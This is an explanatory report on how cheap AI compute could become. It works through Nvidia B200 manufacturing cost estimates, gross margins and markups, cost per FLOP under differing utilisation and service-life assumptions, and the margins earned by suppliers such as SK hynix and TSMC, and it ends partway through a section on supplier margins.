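# Manufacturing cost per FLOP and how cheap AI compute could become

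## What does it mean to call manufacturing cost a floor?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium, together with its attached memory. Training a leading AI model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, reports in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist. One way to judge how far the price of computing could fall is to start from what an accelerator costs to make.

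Manufacturing cost here means what the chip's designer pays to have one more working accelerator made, excluding research, software and the designer's own profit. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates this cost at about $6,400 for Nvidia's B200, which came out in 2024 and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. If the price fell to cost, the same budget would buy roughly five or six times as many chips. The $6,400 is a lower limit on the price only for some decisions and over some periods, and it is itself a total of other prices that can change.

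### Units, parts and firms

Researchers count computing work in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. This rate depends on the number format, since a chip works roughly twice as fast on numbers half as long. Some makers also advertise a "sparse" rate, which includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips; the "dense" rate excludes them. Researchers need these units because the price of a chip is a poor guide to the price of computing. The price of Nvidia's flagship accelerator rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI.

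High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging account for much of the manufacturing cost. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. It is now the most expensive component of an accelerator. Advanced packaging joins the memory stacks and the processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) into one module.

Several kinds of firm share the money a buyer pays, and each seller's price becomes a cost to the next firm in the chain. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM and ship it to TSMC for packaging. Nvidia designs and sells accelerators, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. Server builders put the accelerators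 into finished machines. Cloud providers such as CoreWeave buy the machines and rent them out by the hour, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of that capacity. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models.

### From margin to markup

Companies usually report the gap between price and cost as a gross margin, the share of the selling price left after the cost of making the product. For the price of compute, the markup is often more convenient: price divided by manufacturing cost. With price P, cost C and gross margin m = 1 − C/P, the conversion is

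markup = P / C = 1 / (1 − m)

| Gross margin | Markup | Price of a chip that costs $6,400 to make |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 | $12,800 |
| 75% | 4.0 | $25,600 |
| 82% | 5.6 | $35,600 |

A B200 at around $35,000 is in the bottom row. The middle row is close to the 74.8% company-wide gross margin that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in October 2026.

The margin is also the largest percentage by which the price can fall before it reaches manufacturing cost, and the markup is how many times as many chips a dollar would buy at that point. With a 75% margin, the price can fall by at most 75%, and a dollar would then buy four times as many chips. Raising the margin from 50% to 51% increases the markup only from 2.00 to 2.04, while raising it from 82% to 83% increases the markup from 5.56 to 5.88. Small errors in an estimated margin therefore change the markup considerably when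 the margin is high. For the B200, the range of reported selling prices alone implies a margin of 79% to 84% and a markup of 4.7 to 6.3.

### Three costs, and how long each one binds

A cost is a floor on price if sellers would stop supplying at any lower price. Which costs a seller can still avoid by stopping depends on how far ahead it is planning. Accelerators have three such costs, and "the floor" can mean any of them.

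The lowest floor is the cash cost of running a chip that already exists. An accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts. At an assumed electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 8 cents an hour, or about $700 for a year of continuous use, plus cooling, repairs and staff. An owner who paid $35,000 for the chip has spent that money whether the chip runs or not, so renting it out at any rate above the running cost is better than switching it off. OpenStax's *8.2 How Perfectly Competitive Firms Make Output Decisions*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives an everyday example. A yoga centre owes $10,000 a month in rent until its lease ends, whether or not it opens, and must pay its teachers $15,000 a month if it does. It should therefore open only if its revenue covers the teachers' pay. With $20,000 of revenue, it loses $5,000 by opening and $10,000 by closing, so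 it opens. With $10,000 of revenue, it would lose $15,000 by opening, so it closes.

Running cost is likewise a floor on the hourly rent of accelerators already in service. Rents can stay at that floor while there are more accelerators than customers want, which can last at most until the surplus chips wear out. Nobody would buy a new accelerator expecting rents that low.

A chipmaker does better not to make new chips if it expects to sell them for less than they cost to manufacture. Suppose Nvidia is deciding whether to order another batch of B200s. The design and software are finished and TSMC's plants are built, so Nvidia cannot recover its past spending by ordering nothing. The order would add about $6,400 per chip to its bills and is worth placing only if Nvidia expects to sell the chips for more than that. Manufacturing cost is therefore a floor over the time it takes to place and fill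 orders for a current design, which is months or perhaps a couple of years. Even then, it applies only to spending that Nvidia can still avoid, so finished chips in a warehouse, or wafers under a contract that it cannot cancel, can sell for less.

Over longer periods the price must also pay for research, new factories and a return on investors' money. This full long-run cost can be far above the cost of one more unit. Suppose a publisher spends $900,000 on writing and editing a textbook, then prints copies for $10 each and sells them for $40. The gross margin is 75% and the markup is four, much like Nvidia's. If 30,000 people buy the book, the publisher only breaks even, because the $30 left over from each copy adds up to $900,000. With 90,000 buyers it makes $1.8 million at the same gross margin.

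Breaking even would not satisfy the investors either. If they advanced the $900,000 two years before the sales and want a 10% annual return, sales have to bring in $1.089 million more than the printing costs, which means charging 30,000 buyers $46.30 each. Once the book exists, an order for extra copies at $12 each is still worth filling, but a publisher who had foreseen a price of $12 would never have commissioned the book.

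A company can therefore have a high gross margin and still make no profit. Nvidia is far from that position. In the quarter to October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion and its operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion. Its 74.8% gross margin implies that the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. Selling them at that cost would have left nothing to pay the operating expenses. Covering both would have taken about $38 billion, a third of its revenue. Research and overheads thus put Nvidia's long-run floor roughly 30% above its manufacturing cost, before any return to shareholders. This percentage depends heavily on volume. A rival with the same research bill and a tenth of the sales would need a price more than four times its manufacturing cost to break even.

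The long-run cost limits how low prices can stay over the years it takes to design a new generation of chips or build a factory. The economics text *10.1 Reactions of Competitive Firms* explains that a firm whose price covers its avoidable costs but not its full costs keeps producing without replacing its capital, and leaves the business if it expects that price to last. In the accelerator market, such firms would keep delivering existing designs but largely stop spending on the next ones. In theory, according to the same text, when no single firm can influence the price, competition tends to push it down until it settles at the lowest achievable long-run average cost. The accelerator market does not fit that description well, because Nvidia's chips accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

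### Why the manufacturing cost itself moves

The $6,400 is a sum of estimated input costs, not a physical limit. Epoch AI added up what Nvidia probably pays for each input: processor dies cut from silicon wafers at about $17,000 a wafer, HBM at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, packaging, smaller components, and an allowance for modules that fail. Almost none of these prices are public, so the researchers gave most of the uncertain quantities a range of plausible values and sampled from those ranges many times to get a distribution for the total.

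Each of those inputs is another company's product, and its price includes that company's margin. The B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM, worth about $2,900 at the prices in the estimate. If memory makers doubled their price, the chip's manufacturing cost would rise to at least $9,300, even though nothing about how it is made had changed. If they sold at their own cost, that cost would fall. One memory maker, SK hynix (2026), reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026, across all its products.

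Markups at successive stages multiply. If a memory maker charges twice its cost and the chip designer then charges four times its own cost, the final buyer pays eight times what the memory cost to produce. If one company bought the memory maker, the foundry and the chip designer, it would report a much lower manufacturing cost per accelerator, even though the workers, machines and materials were the same. "Selling at cost" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whose cost, and the B200 estimate uses the cost to Nvidia.

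Some of a supplier's margin also can't be removed, because TSMC and the memory makers, like Nvidia, have to fund research and repay investors. If wafer prices covered only the cost of making one more wafer, the next factory would not get built. The cost Nvidia records for one more chip therefore already includes part of its suppliers' long-run costs.

Experience on the production line can also lower the manufacturing cost. When a package fails its test, the dies and memory inside are lost. Epoch AI estimates that 65% to 95% of packages pass, which puts the loss per working B200 between $420 and $1,700. Raising the yield from 65% to 95% would therefore cut the cost of each chip by over $1,000, even if no supplier lowered its prices.

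Making one more chip can also cost much more than the average when factories are full. Epoch AI's packaging figure is an average, because it divides an estimate of what Nvidia pays TSMC for packaging by the number of Blackwell chips shipped. In OpenStax's example of a raspberry farm, increasing output from 80 to 100 packs raises the average cost per pack from $2.88 to $4.00, but raises the cost of an additional pack from $4.00 to $10.40. For accelerators, memory and packaging are in tight supply, and a chip designer who wants more of either at short notice may have to outbid another customer.

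A scarcity rent is the part of a price that exists only because supply cannot yet meet demand, and Nvidia's suppliers can earn one as well as Nvidia. Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. If new memory plants ended the shortage sooner, HBM would get cheaper, and so the manufacturing cost of an accelerator would fall. A glut could therefore reduce Nvidia's markup and lower the manufacturing cost floor at the same time.

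## How does the cost of a chip become a cost per FLOP?

A developer planning a training run wants to know what a given amount of arithmetic will cost. To get there from the cost of a chip, divide by all the useful arithmetic the chip will do before its owner retires it:

cost per FLOP = C / (F × u × a × T)

C is the manufacturing cost of one working chip, and F is its peak speed in FLOP/s. The utilisation, u, is the fraction of that peak that a training run achieves while it is running. The share of time the chip is in use is a, which is lower than 1 if the chip spends time idle, restarting after a crash or repeating lost work. T is the chip's service life in seconds, which is about 126 million for a life of four years.

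For F, Nvidia publishes a specification. It rates a board of eight B200s at 36 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. That is the sparse rate, and the dense rate is half of it, so each chip has a dense peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Assume 40% utilisation and four years of uninterrupted service. One chip then performs

2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1 × 1.26 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

At $6,400 a chip, this comes to about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁰ dollars per FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes the lifetime output of about 880 chips, which cost $5.6 million to make and would sell for $31 million at $35,000 each. A developer would use more chips to finish sooner. With 12,900 chips, for example, the run would take 100 days instead of four years and use 7% of each chip's life.

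These figures cover only the chips, not servers, networks or power. Of the disputed inputs, the manufacturing cost is known most precisely. It is probably right to within about 15%, whereas plausible values of utilisation differ by a factor of three or four.

### The $6,400 and the two yields

Epoch AI's estimate breaks down as follows. The last part is what remains after subtracting the other four from the total.

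| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000 ($420–1,700) | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly, testing | about $500 | 8% |
| Total | about $6,400 ($5,700–7,300) | 100% |

Epoch AI treated some values in its ranges as more likely than others. For the fraction of processor dies that work, the most likely value is 60%, and the probability falls linearly to zero at 40% and 70%. The memory price also has a triangular distribution, with its peak at $15 per gigabyte.

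The researchers estimated the packaging cost per chip by starting with TSMC's revenue from all advanced packaging. They took the 70% to 85% that probably comes from CoWoS, the type of packaging the B200 uses, and multiplied that by Nvidia's 63% to 70% share of CoWoS capacity. Nvidia's packages are unusually large and complex, so the researchers allowed for Nvidia paying up to 1.3 times what its share of capacity would suggest. They then divided the total by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

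Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly samples from all these ranges, gives totals from $5,700 to $7,300, according to gentic.news, a technology news site. This range reflects only the uncertainties that the researchers included. Samsung and SK hynix have since raised the price of this type of memory by nearly 20% for 2026 deliveries, according to IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy. That would add roughly $700 per chip.

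Yield affects the cost of a working chip at two points. Write L for the cost of the silicon for two dies before any rejects, M for memory, K for packaging and A for the other components:

C = (L / die yield + M) / packaging yield + K + A

Die yield has a fairly small effect on the cost of a chip, even though the dies do all the computing, because L, the cost of the dies before yield losses, is only about $540. At a 60% yield the dies cost $900 per chip, and at 40% they cost $1,350. With a packaging yield of 80%, that drop in die yield raises the cost of the finished chip by about $560, or 9%. TSMC tests dies before packaging them, so a bad die wastes only its own piece of a wafer.

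A failed package wastes about $3,800 of dies and memory. If the packaging yield fell by the same 20 points, from 80% to 60%, the chip would cost nearly $1,600 (25%) more. K is not divided by the yield because Epoch AI already calculated it per good package. Chips with simpler packaging lose much less to failed packages. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data puts packaging yields at 95% to 99% for the older CoWoS process used in Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

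Die yield is unlikely to become more important soon. Epoch AI found that processor dies stayed at 13% to 14% of component spending across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips from early 2024 to late 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%.

### How much of the peak do developers use?

To measure utilisation, developers count the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a run processes each second, multiply by the FLOP the model needs per token, and divide by the chips' peak FLOP/s. Training takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter, which is a number the model learns. Two are the multiplication and addition used to make a prediction, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter. The count excludes arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory.

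The 40% in the worked example is more a target than an average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends aiming above it. A researcher quoted in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* thought most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40%. xAI was getting about 11% from around 500,000 Nvidia chips, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. The same researcher called that appallingly low.

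Nvidia's engineers did better under favourable conditions. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), they trained DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, on 256 of the slightly faster Blackwell chips in the GB200, which pairs two of them with a conventional processor. Each chip sustained 857 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 34% of its dense peak of 2,500 trillion. This was a tuned benchmark in which the engineers forced the work to spread evenly across the chips.

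The most detailed account of a real run is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the AI developer Reflection. Reflection pretrained its Beam model for 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s, which have the same dense 16-bit peak as the B200. Utilisation was 21% once training speed had settled, but it averaged 18% because the chips took a median of 34 minutes after each restart to return to 90% of full speed. The job had to recover from failures 103 times. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into training steps that Reflection kept, although the cluster was doing other work for 1.7 of the 21.9 days. That share was 92% in the last fifth of the run, after a batch of fixes.

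Multiplying 18% by 77% gives an overall u × a of 14%. Beam's size and training data give a rough check. It uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so at six FLOP per parameter per token it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At peak speed, the chips could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, so the useful fraction was 13%.

At 14% utilization, the chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run cost $16 million to make and $88 million to buy. At xAI's 11%, they cost about $20 million and $112 million, assuming that xAI's figure already counts idle time. A developer at xAI's level could save more by reaching 40% utilization than by persuading Nvidia to halve its price.

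Part of the shortfall comes from the models' design. Beam and DeepSeek-V3 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The chips must store all 685 billion, send tokens to one another to reach the right experts, and multiply many small matrices instead of a few large ones. Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time in a conventional model and under 50% in DeepSeek-V3.

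Even so, according to the same engineers, mixture-of-experts models have cut training costs by around a factor of ten compared with conventional models of equal quality, because they need much less arithmetic. A developer who picked the design with the lowest cost per FLOP could therefore end up paying more for the finished model.

Chips sometimes cannot reach their advertised peak. In tests for *LLMQ* (2025), the L40S, an Nvidia data-centre chip, reached 270 trillion FLOP/s on a single large matrix multiplication, against an advertised 362 trillion. Two consumer chips slightly exceeded their advertised peaks in the same test. Differences in utilisation between chips therefore partly reflect how optimistic the advertised peaks are.

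### Service life and the cost of money

Accelerators can physically last much longer than four years. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud was retiring its last P100s nine years after launch, and that Microsoft's cloud kept the V100 for eight years. On one academic cluster, operators replaced 0.4% of A100s and 0.8% of H100s per year. The large cloud companies assume a useful life of about six years in their accounts.

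The investor Michael Burry argues that six years is too long and estimates that the largest companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) finds the companies' assumptions not unreasonable, but *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that an old chip that still works does not prove that the accounting is right. For a cost per FLOP, a chip's life ends when its computing is worth less than its electricity and upkeep, and newer chips can bring that date forward. Four years is a middling assumption between the companies' six and the sceptics' three.

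The formula so far also treats a dollar spent today as equal to a dollar's worth of computing four years from now. A buyer has to pay for the chip up front, with money that could have earned a return elsewhere. To include this, replace the purchase cost with a constant annual charge that repays it over n years with interest at rate r:

annual charge = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The cost per FLOP is then the annual charge divided by the FLOP performed in a year. With r at 10% and n at 4, the charge is 31.5% of the purchase cost. For a $6,400 chip, that is about $2,020 a year, 26% more than the $1,600 from dividing the purchase cost by four. The table applies this to the run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

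| Service life | Chips at $6,400, no financing | With 10% cost of capital | Chips at $35,000, no financing | With 10% cost of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $7.5m | $9.1m | $41m | $50m |
| 4 years | $5.6m | $7.1m | $31m | $39m |
| 6 years | $3.8m | $5.2m | $21m | $28m |

Financing reduces the savings from a longer life. Extending a chip's life from three years to six halves the cost if capital is free, but reduces it by only 43% if capital costs 10%. A constant charge also assumes that a chip's computing is worth as much in its last year as in its first. Zeoli argues that these chips' earning power is concentrated in their early years. If so, a developer who trains on new chips should bear more than a proportional share of their cost, and the table's figures are somewhat too low for a frontier training run.

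### Fewer bits

All of this assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's figure for the B200's peak dense throughput doubles to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and doubles again to 9 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers. The cost per FLOP would halve each time if utilisation stayed at 40%, but measured gains have been much smaller.

| Format | Dense peak of a B200 | 10²⁶ FLOP at manufacturing cost, if utilisation stays at 40% | Measured speed relative to 16-bit | Cost at the measured speed |
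| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $5.6m | 1 | $5.6m |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $2.8m | 1.2 | $4.6m |
| 4-bit | 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $1.4m | 1.5–2.0 | $2.8–3.8m |

The 8-bit measurement comes from Nvidia's benchmark on DeepSeek-V3, where the speed rose from 857 to 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The chip's peak speed doubled, so utilisation fell to 21%. Lower precision mainly speeds up the matrix multiplications, and if those take less than half of the running time, doubling their speed saves less than a quarter of the total time.

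The 4-bit range is from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026), which reports training speeds for a conventional model with 8 billion parameters on Blackwell chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, each chip processed 18,800 tokens a second. In 4-bit arithmetic, it processed 27,600 with Nvidia's standard software and 37,900 with Hu's fastest version, compared with about 75,000 implied by the specification. Converting numbers to 4 bits itself takes time, because the chip has to compute a shared scale factor for each small block of numbers and repack the data in different layouts for the different steps of training.

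A 4-bit operation is also less exact. One of Hu's fast versions finished with a training loss (the model's prediction error) 2.1% higher than the 16-bit run. A more cautious recipe, which kept the last four blocks of the model in 16 bits, finished 0.9% higher and ran at 27,100 tokens a second. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers similarly kept about 15% of the model in 16 bits. They also found that training in a coarser 4-bit format took considerably more data to reach the same loss, and processing that data takes extra operations, which offset some of the saving per operation.

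It is easy to confuse sparse and dense figures, which introduces a factor-of-two error. With the sparse peak, the chips in the worked example would appear to cost $2.8 million, but chips reach that rate only when half of the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern, which ordinary training does not produce. Nvidia's specification page gives a dense figure of 32 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP/s for a board of eight Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, but a sparse figure of 36 × 10¹⁵ for eight B200s, which makes the newer board look slower. The dense figure for the B200 board is 18 × 10¹⁵.

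The choice of number format will matter even more for Rubin, whose preliminary 4-bit training rate is almost nine times its 16-bit rate. If a cost per FLOP for Rubin doesn't specify the format, it could be ambiguous by almost a factor of nine.

### When memory is the bottleneck

A chip can multiply only the numbers that have reached its processor. According to Nvidia's specification, each of the two Blackwell chips in a GB200 has 8 trillion bytes a second of memory bandwidth and can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ dense 16-bit FLOP/s. The chip therefore has to perform about 310 operations for every byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy.

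Pretraining can often manage this, because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and reuses each parameter for all of them. A finished model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read all the parameters involved for every token. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. A chip serving a single user would reach about 0.3% of its peak, however cheap its FLOP were. It would still look fully occupied. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that a chip limited by its memory can report high activity while its FLOP utilisation drops.

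Operators get around this by batching, or handling many users' requests at once, so that each parameter the chip reads serves all of them. In the simplest case, about 310 simultaneous requests would balance the two limits. A mixture-of-experts model needs many more, because each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens. The chip also has to read the record of each user's conversation from memory, and batching doesn't reduce those reads because each record is separate.

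Dividing the whole $6,400 by FLOP treats the cost of memory as a cost of arithmetic, which can be misleading when chips have different amounts of memory. The B300, an upgraded B200, has the same 16-bit peak but 288 gigabytes of memory, 50% more than the B200. At Epoch AI's prices for memory and packaging, it would cost about a third more to make, and so about a third more per 16-bit FLOP. But the extra memory lets it serve more users at once or handle longer conversations, which can easily be worth the money to a company that runs models.

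Much of training now also consists of running models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and then learns from the results. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for this stage of Beam's training, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generating attempts for every chip that updated the model. Around four-fifths of the chips were therefore generating attempts. Cost per FLOP is least informative for this kind of work, so the worked example fits pretraining much better.

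Analysts usually compare the cost of running models per million tokens at a given response speed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* does this for the B200 and a 72-chip GB200 rack, using recorded sessions of AI agents writing code. Most of each request repeats earlier text, for which the system reuses stored results instead of recomputing them, so multiplying the tokens in each request by the FLOP per token would count a lot of arithmetic the chips never do.

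## How much of a chip's price is margin, and who earns it?

Nvidia's accounts give a second measure of the gap between price and cost, covering everything the company sells. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. After operating expenses of $9.2 billion, its operating income was $77.5 billion.

That margin is lower than the 80% or so implied by the B200 estimate. Nvidia's other businesses account for little of the difference, because data-centre products bring in 93% of revenue. Even if everything else earned a margin of only 50%, data-centre products would average under 77%. A more likely reason is that Nvidia increasingly sells whole racks. These combine processors with networking and other components that have different cost structures (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). If a customer buys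 a B200 for $35,000 along with $10,000 of boards, network switches and conventional processors that cost Nvidia $5,000, Nvidia's margin is 82% on the chip and 50% on the rest, which averages 74.7% on the whole sale. The previous generation's chip, the H100, also had a high gross margin, which Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024) put above 85% in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*.

Cost of sales also includes losses that an estimate based on parts leaves out. In early 2025, new US export rules left Nvidia with inventory of the H20, a chip it had designed for China. In its August accounts, NVIDIA (2026) reports a $4.5 billion charge for the H20 in the first quarter of the previous fiscal year. Gross margin for the first half of that year was 66.6%, and would have been about 71% without the charge.

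### How far could Nvidia cut its prices?

Prices that only covered Nvidia's cost of sales would be about 25% of today's level. Covering operating expenses as well takes about 33% at the present volume of sales. Only the 33% depends on volume, because operating expenses, unlike spending on parts, do not rise and fall with the number of chips sold. If v is the number of units sold relative to the October quarter, then

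break-even price, as a share of today's = 0.25 + 0.08 / v

If Nvidia sold half as many chips at today's prices, its revenue would fall by half to $57.9 billion and its cost of sales would fall to $14.6 billion, but its operating expenses would stay at $9.2 billion. These costs would total 41% of revenue, so Nvidia could cut its prices by 59% before it made a loss, compared with 67% at the present volume. At twice the present volume, it could cut them by 71%.

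Revenue could also halve because Nvidia halved its prices and sold the same number of chips. Its costs would still be $38.3 billion, leaving an operating profit of $19.6 billion, and the break-even price would stay at 33% of the original. A fall in revenue raises the break-even price only if Nvidia sells fewer chips.

Nvidia could also cut its operating expenses, which were only $5.8 billion a year earlier, when revenue was $57.0 billion. If it returned to that level after losing half its volume, the break-even price would be 35% of today's instead of 41%. Most of the cut would have to come from research, which was $7.05 billion of the $8.41 billion total in the July quarter. Customers would notice only some years later, when the next designs came out.

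These percentages include no return for shareholders. At the end of July, Nvidia's assets exceeded its debts by $229 billion. A 10% annual return on that sum is $5.7 billion a quarter, which raises the floor from 33% to 38% before tax. The $5.7 billion is probably too low, because accountants treat research as an expense in the year it happens, so the designs and software Nvidia has built up over decades barely appear among its assets.

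### What the suppliers earn

Much of Nvidia's cost of sales is revenue for TSMC and the memory makers, which also have high margins. The table also gives operating margins, the share of revenue left after production, research and overhead costs.

| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Gross margin | Operating margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | to October | 74.8% | 67% |
| SK hynix | July–September | at least 80% | 80% |
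| Micron | June–August | 87% | 81% |
| Samsung, chip division | July–September | at least 72% | 72% |
| TSMC | July–September | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| ASML | July–September | 57.5% | 42% after tax |

SK hynix's operating margin comes from Nam. Micron's gross margin comes from Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), which attributes it to rising memory prices, and its operating margin comes from a Korean press report, 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026). Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Memory brought in 140.7 trillion of that revenue, according to 박's *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (2026). If the rest of the division broke even, the memory business had an operating margin of 76%.

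TSMC's figures come from a Taiwanese news report, 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, which also puts the gross margin 6.9 percentage points higher than a year earlier. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that the margin slipped from the previous quarter because TSMC was shipping more chips from its new 2-nanometre process. ASML's results are from Nordqvist (2026), *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*.

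The memory makers, except perhaps Samsung, keep more of each dollar of revenue than Nvidia does. ASML has the lowest gross margin in the table, even though it is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines and its customers want more of them in 2027 and 2028 than it plans to build.

The buyer of a B200 pays ASML's margin after TSMC and Nvidia have each marked it up. ASML charges TSMC about 2.4 times what a machine costs to build. TSMC spreads that price over the machine's working life, which adds a little to the cost of each wafer, and sells the wafer for about three times its cost. Nvidia records TSMC's price as its own cost and adds its own markup.

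Suppose lithography machines make up 15% of TSMC's production costs. The $900 of dies in a B200 cost TSMC about $300 to make, including $45 for lithography, of which $26 is ASML's gross margin. If ASML gave up the $26 and TSMC and Nvidia kept the same percentage markups, Nvidia would pay TSMC $78 less and the B200's price would fall by about $420. Nvidia could instead leave its price unchanged and keep the $78.

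### Removing the margins one layer at a time

Estimating suppliers' profit within the B200's $6,400 manufacturing cost requires margins from about the same time as the prices in Epoch AI's estimate. Patel and colleagues identified SK hynix as the supplier of the vast majority of the B200's memory. Epoch AI's memory price predates the increases for 2026, so SK hynix's 80% margin is too recent to use. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix's revenue was 328% higher than a year earlier and its operating profit was 632% higher, which implies an operating margin of about 47% in the third quarter of 2025. TSMC's operating margin in that quarter was 50.6%.

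With those margins, and with Nvidia's operating expenses allocated in proportion to revenue, a $35,000 B200 divides up as follows.

| Where the money goes | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's operating profit | $25,800 | 74% |
| Nvidia's research and overheads | $2,800 | 8% |
| Memory makers' operating profit | $1,700 | 5% |
| TSMC's operating profit | $1,100 | 3% |
| Memory makers' and TSMC's own costs, and all other parts | $3,600 | 10% |

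The suppliers could accept lower profits without giving them up entirely. A reasonable ordinary level is an operating margin of 25%, close to the 26.1% that Micron earned in its 2025 fiscal year, before memory prices took off. A supplier whose costs stay the same while its margin falls from m to n can charge

new price = old price × (1 − m) / (1 − n)

SK hynix's price would fall by 29%, reducing the cost of the memory in one B200 from $2,900 to about $2,070. TSMC's prices for dies and packaging would fall by 34%. Failed packages would also waste less money, because the parts inside them would be cheaper. In the table, the $500 cost of circuit boards, assembly and testing stays the same, and Nvidia is assumed to sell at cost.

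| Supplier margins | Cost of one B200 | Share of a $35,000 price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | $6,400 | 18% |
| Memory makers at 25% | $5,300 | 15% |
| Memory makers and TSMC at 25% | $4,600 | 13% |
| Memory makers and TSMC at zero | $3,600 | 10% |

Every row describes the same physical chip. Even the $3,600 figure includes profits for ASML, chemical companies and power stations, which could also be subtracted.

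The weakest input is SK hynix's 47% margin, which is an average across all its products. HBM was probably more profitable than the rest in 2025. If its margin was 60%, the total with both suppliers at 25% would be $3,900 instead of $4,600. Combining 2025 parts prices with margins from autumn 2026 would wrongly lower the total to $2,700. HBM contract prices rose only about 20% for 2026, which would have raised a 47% margin to about 55% if production costs had stayed the same. Much of the rise to 80% must therefore have come from other memory products. This fits Micron's expectation that sharp increases in HBM prices will narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary memory.

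If HBM's margin rose to 80%, the memory in a B200, which costs $1,550 to make, would sell for about $7,700. The chip would then cost Nvidia around $12,500, almost twice the current estimate.

Reducing both suppliers' margins to 25% would save Nvidia $1,800 a chip, which is small compared with Nvidia's own gross margin of $28,600. If Nvidia kept charging 5.5 times its cost, though, the price would fall by much more, from $35,000 to about $25,000. Whether Nvidia would cut its price that much depends on buyers' alternatives, and it would have little reason to do so if parts became cheaper only for Nvidia.

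### How much of their margins do suppliers need?

The cost of sales at TSMC and SK hynix already includes depreciation, an annual charge for wear on the factories they have built. A supplier with no operating profit could therefore recover what it paid for its old factories, but its investors would get no return and it would have no profits to invest in expansion.

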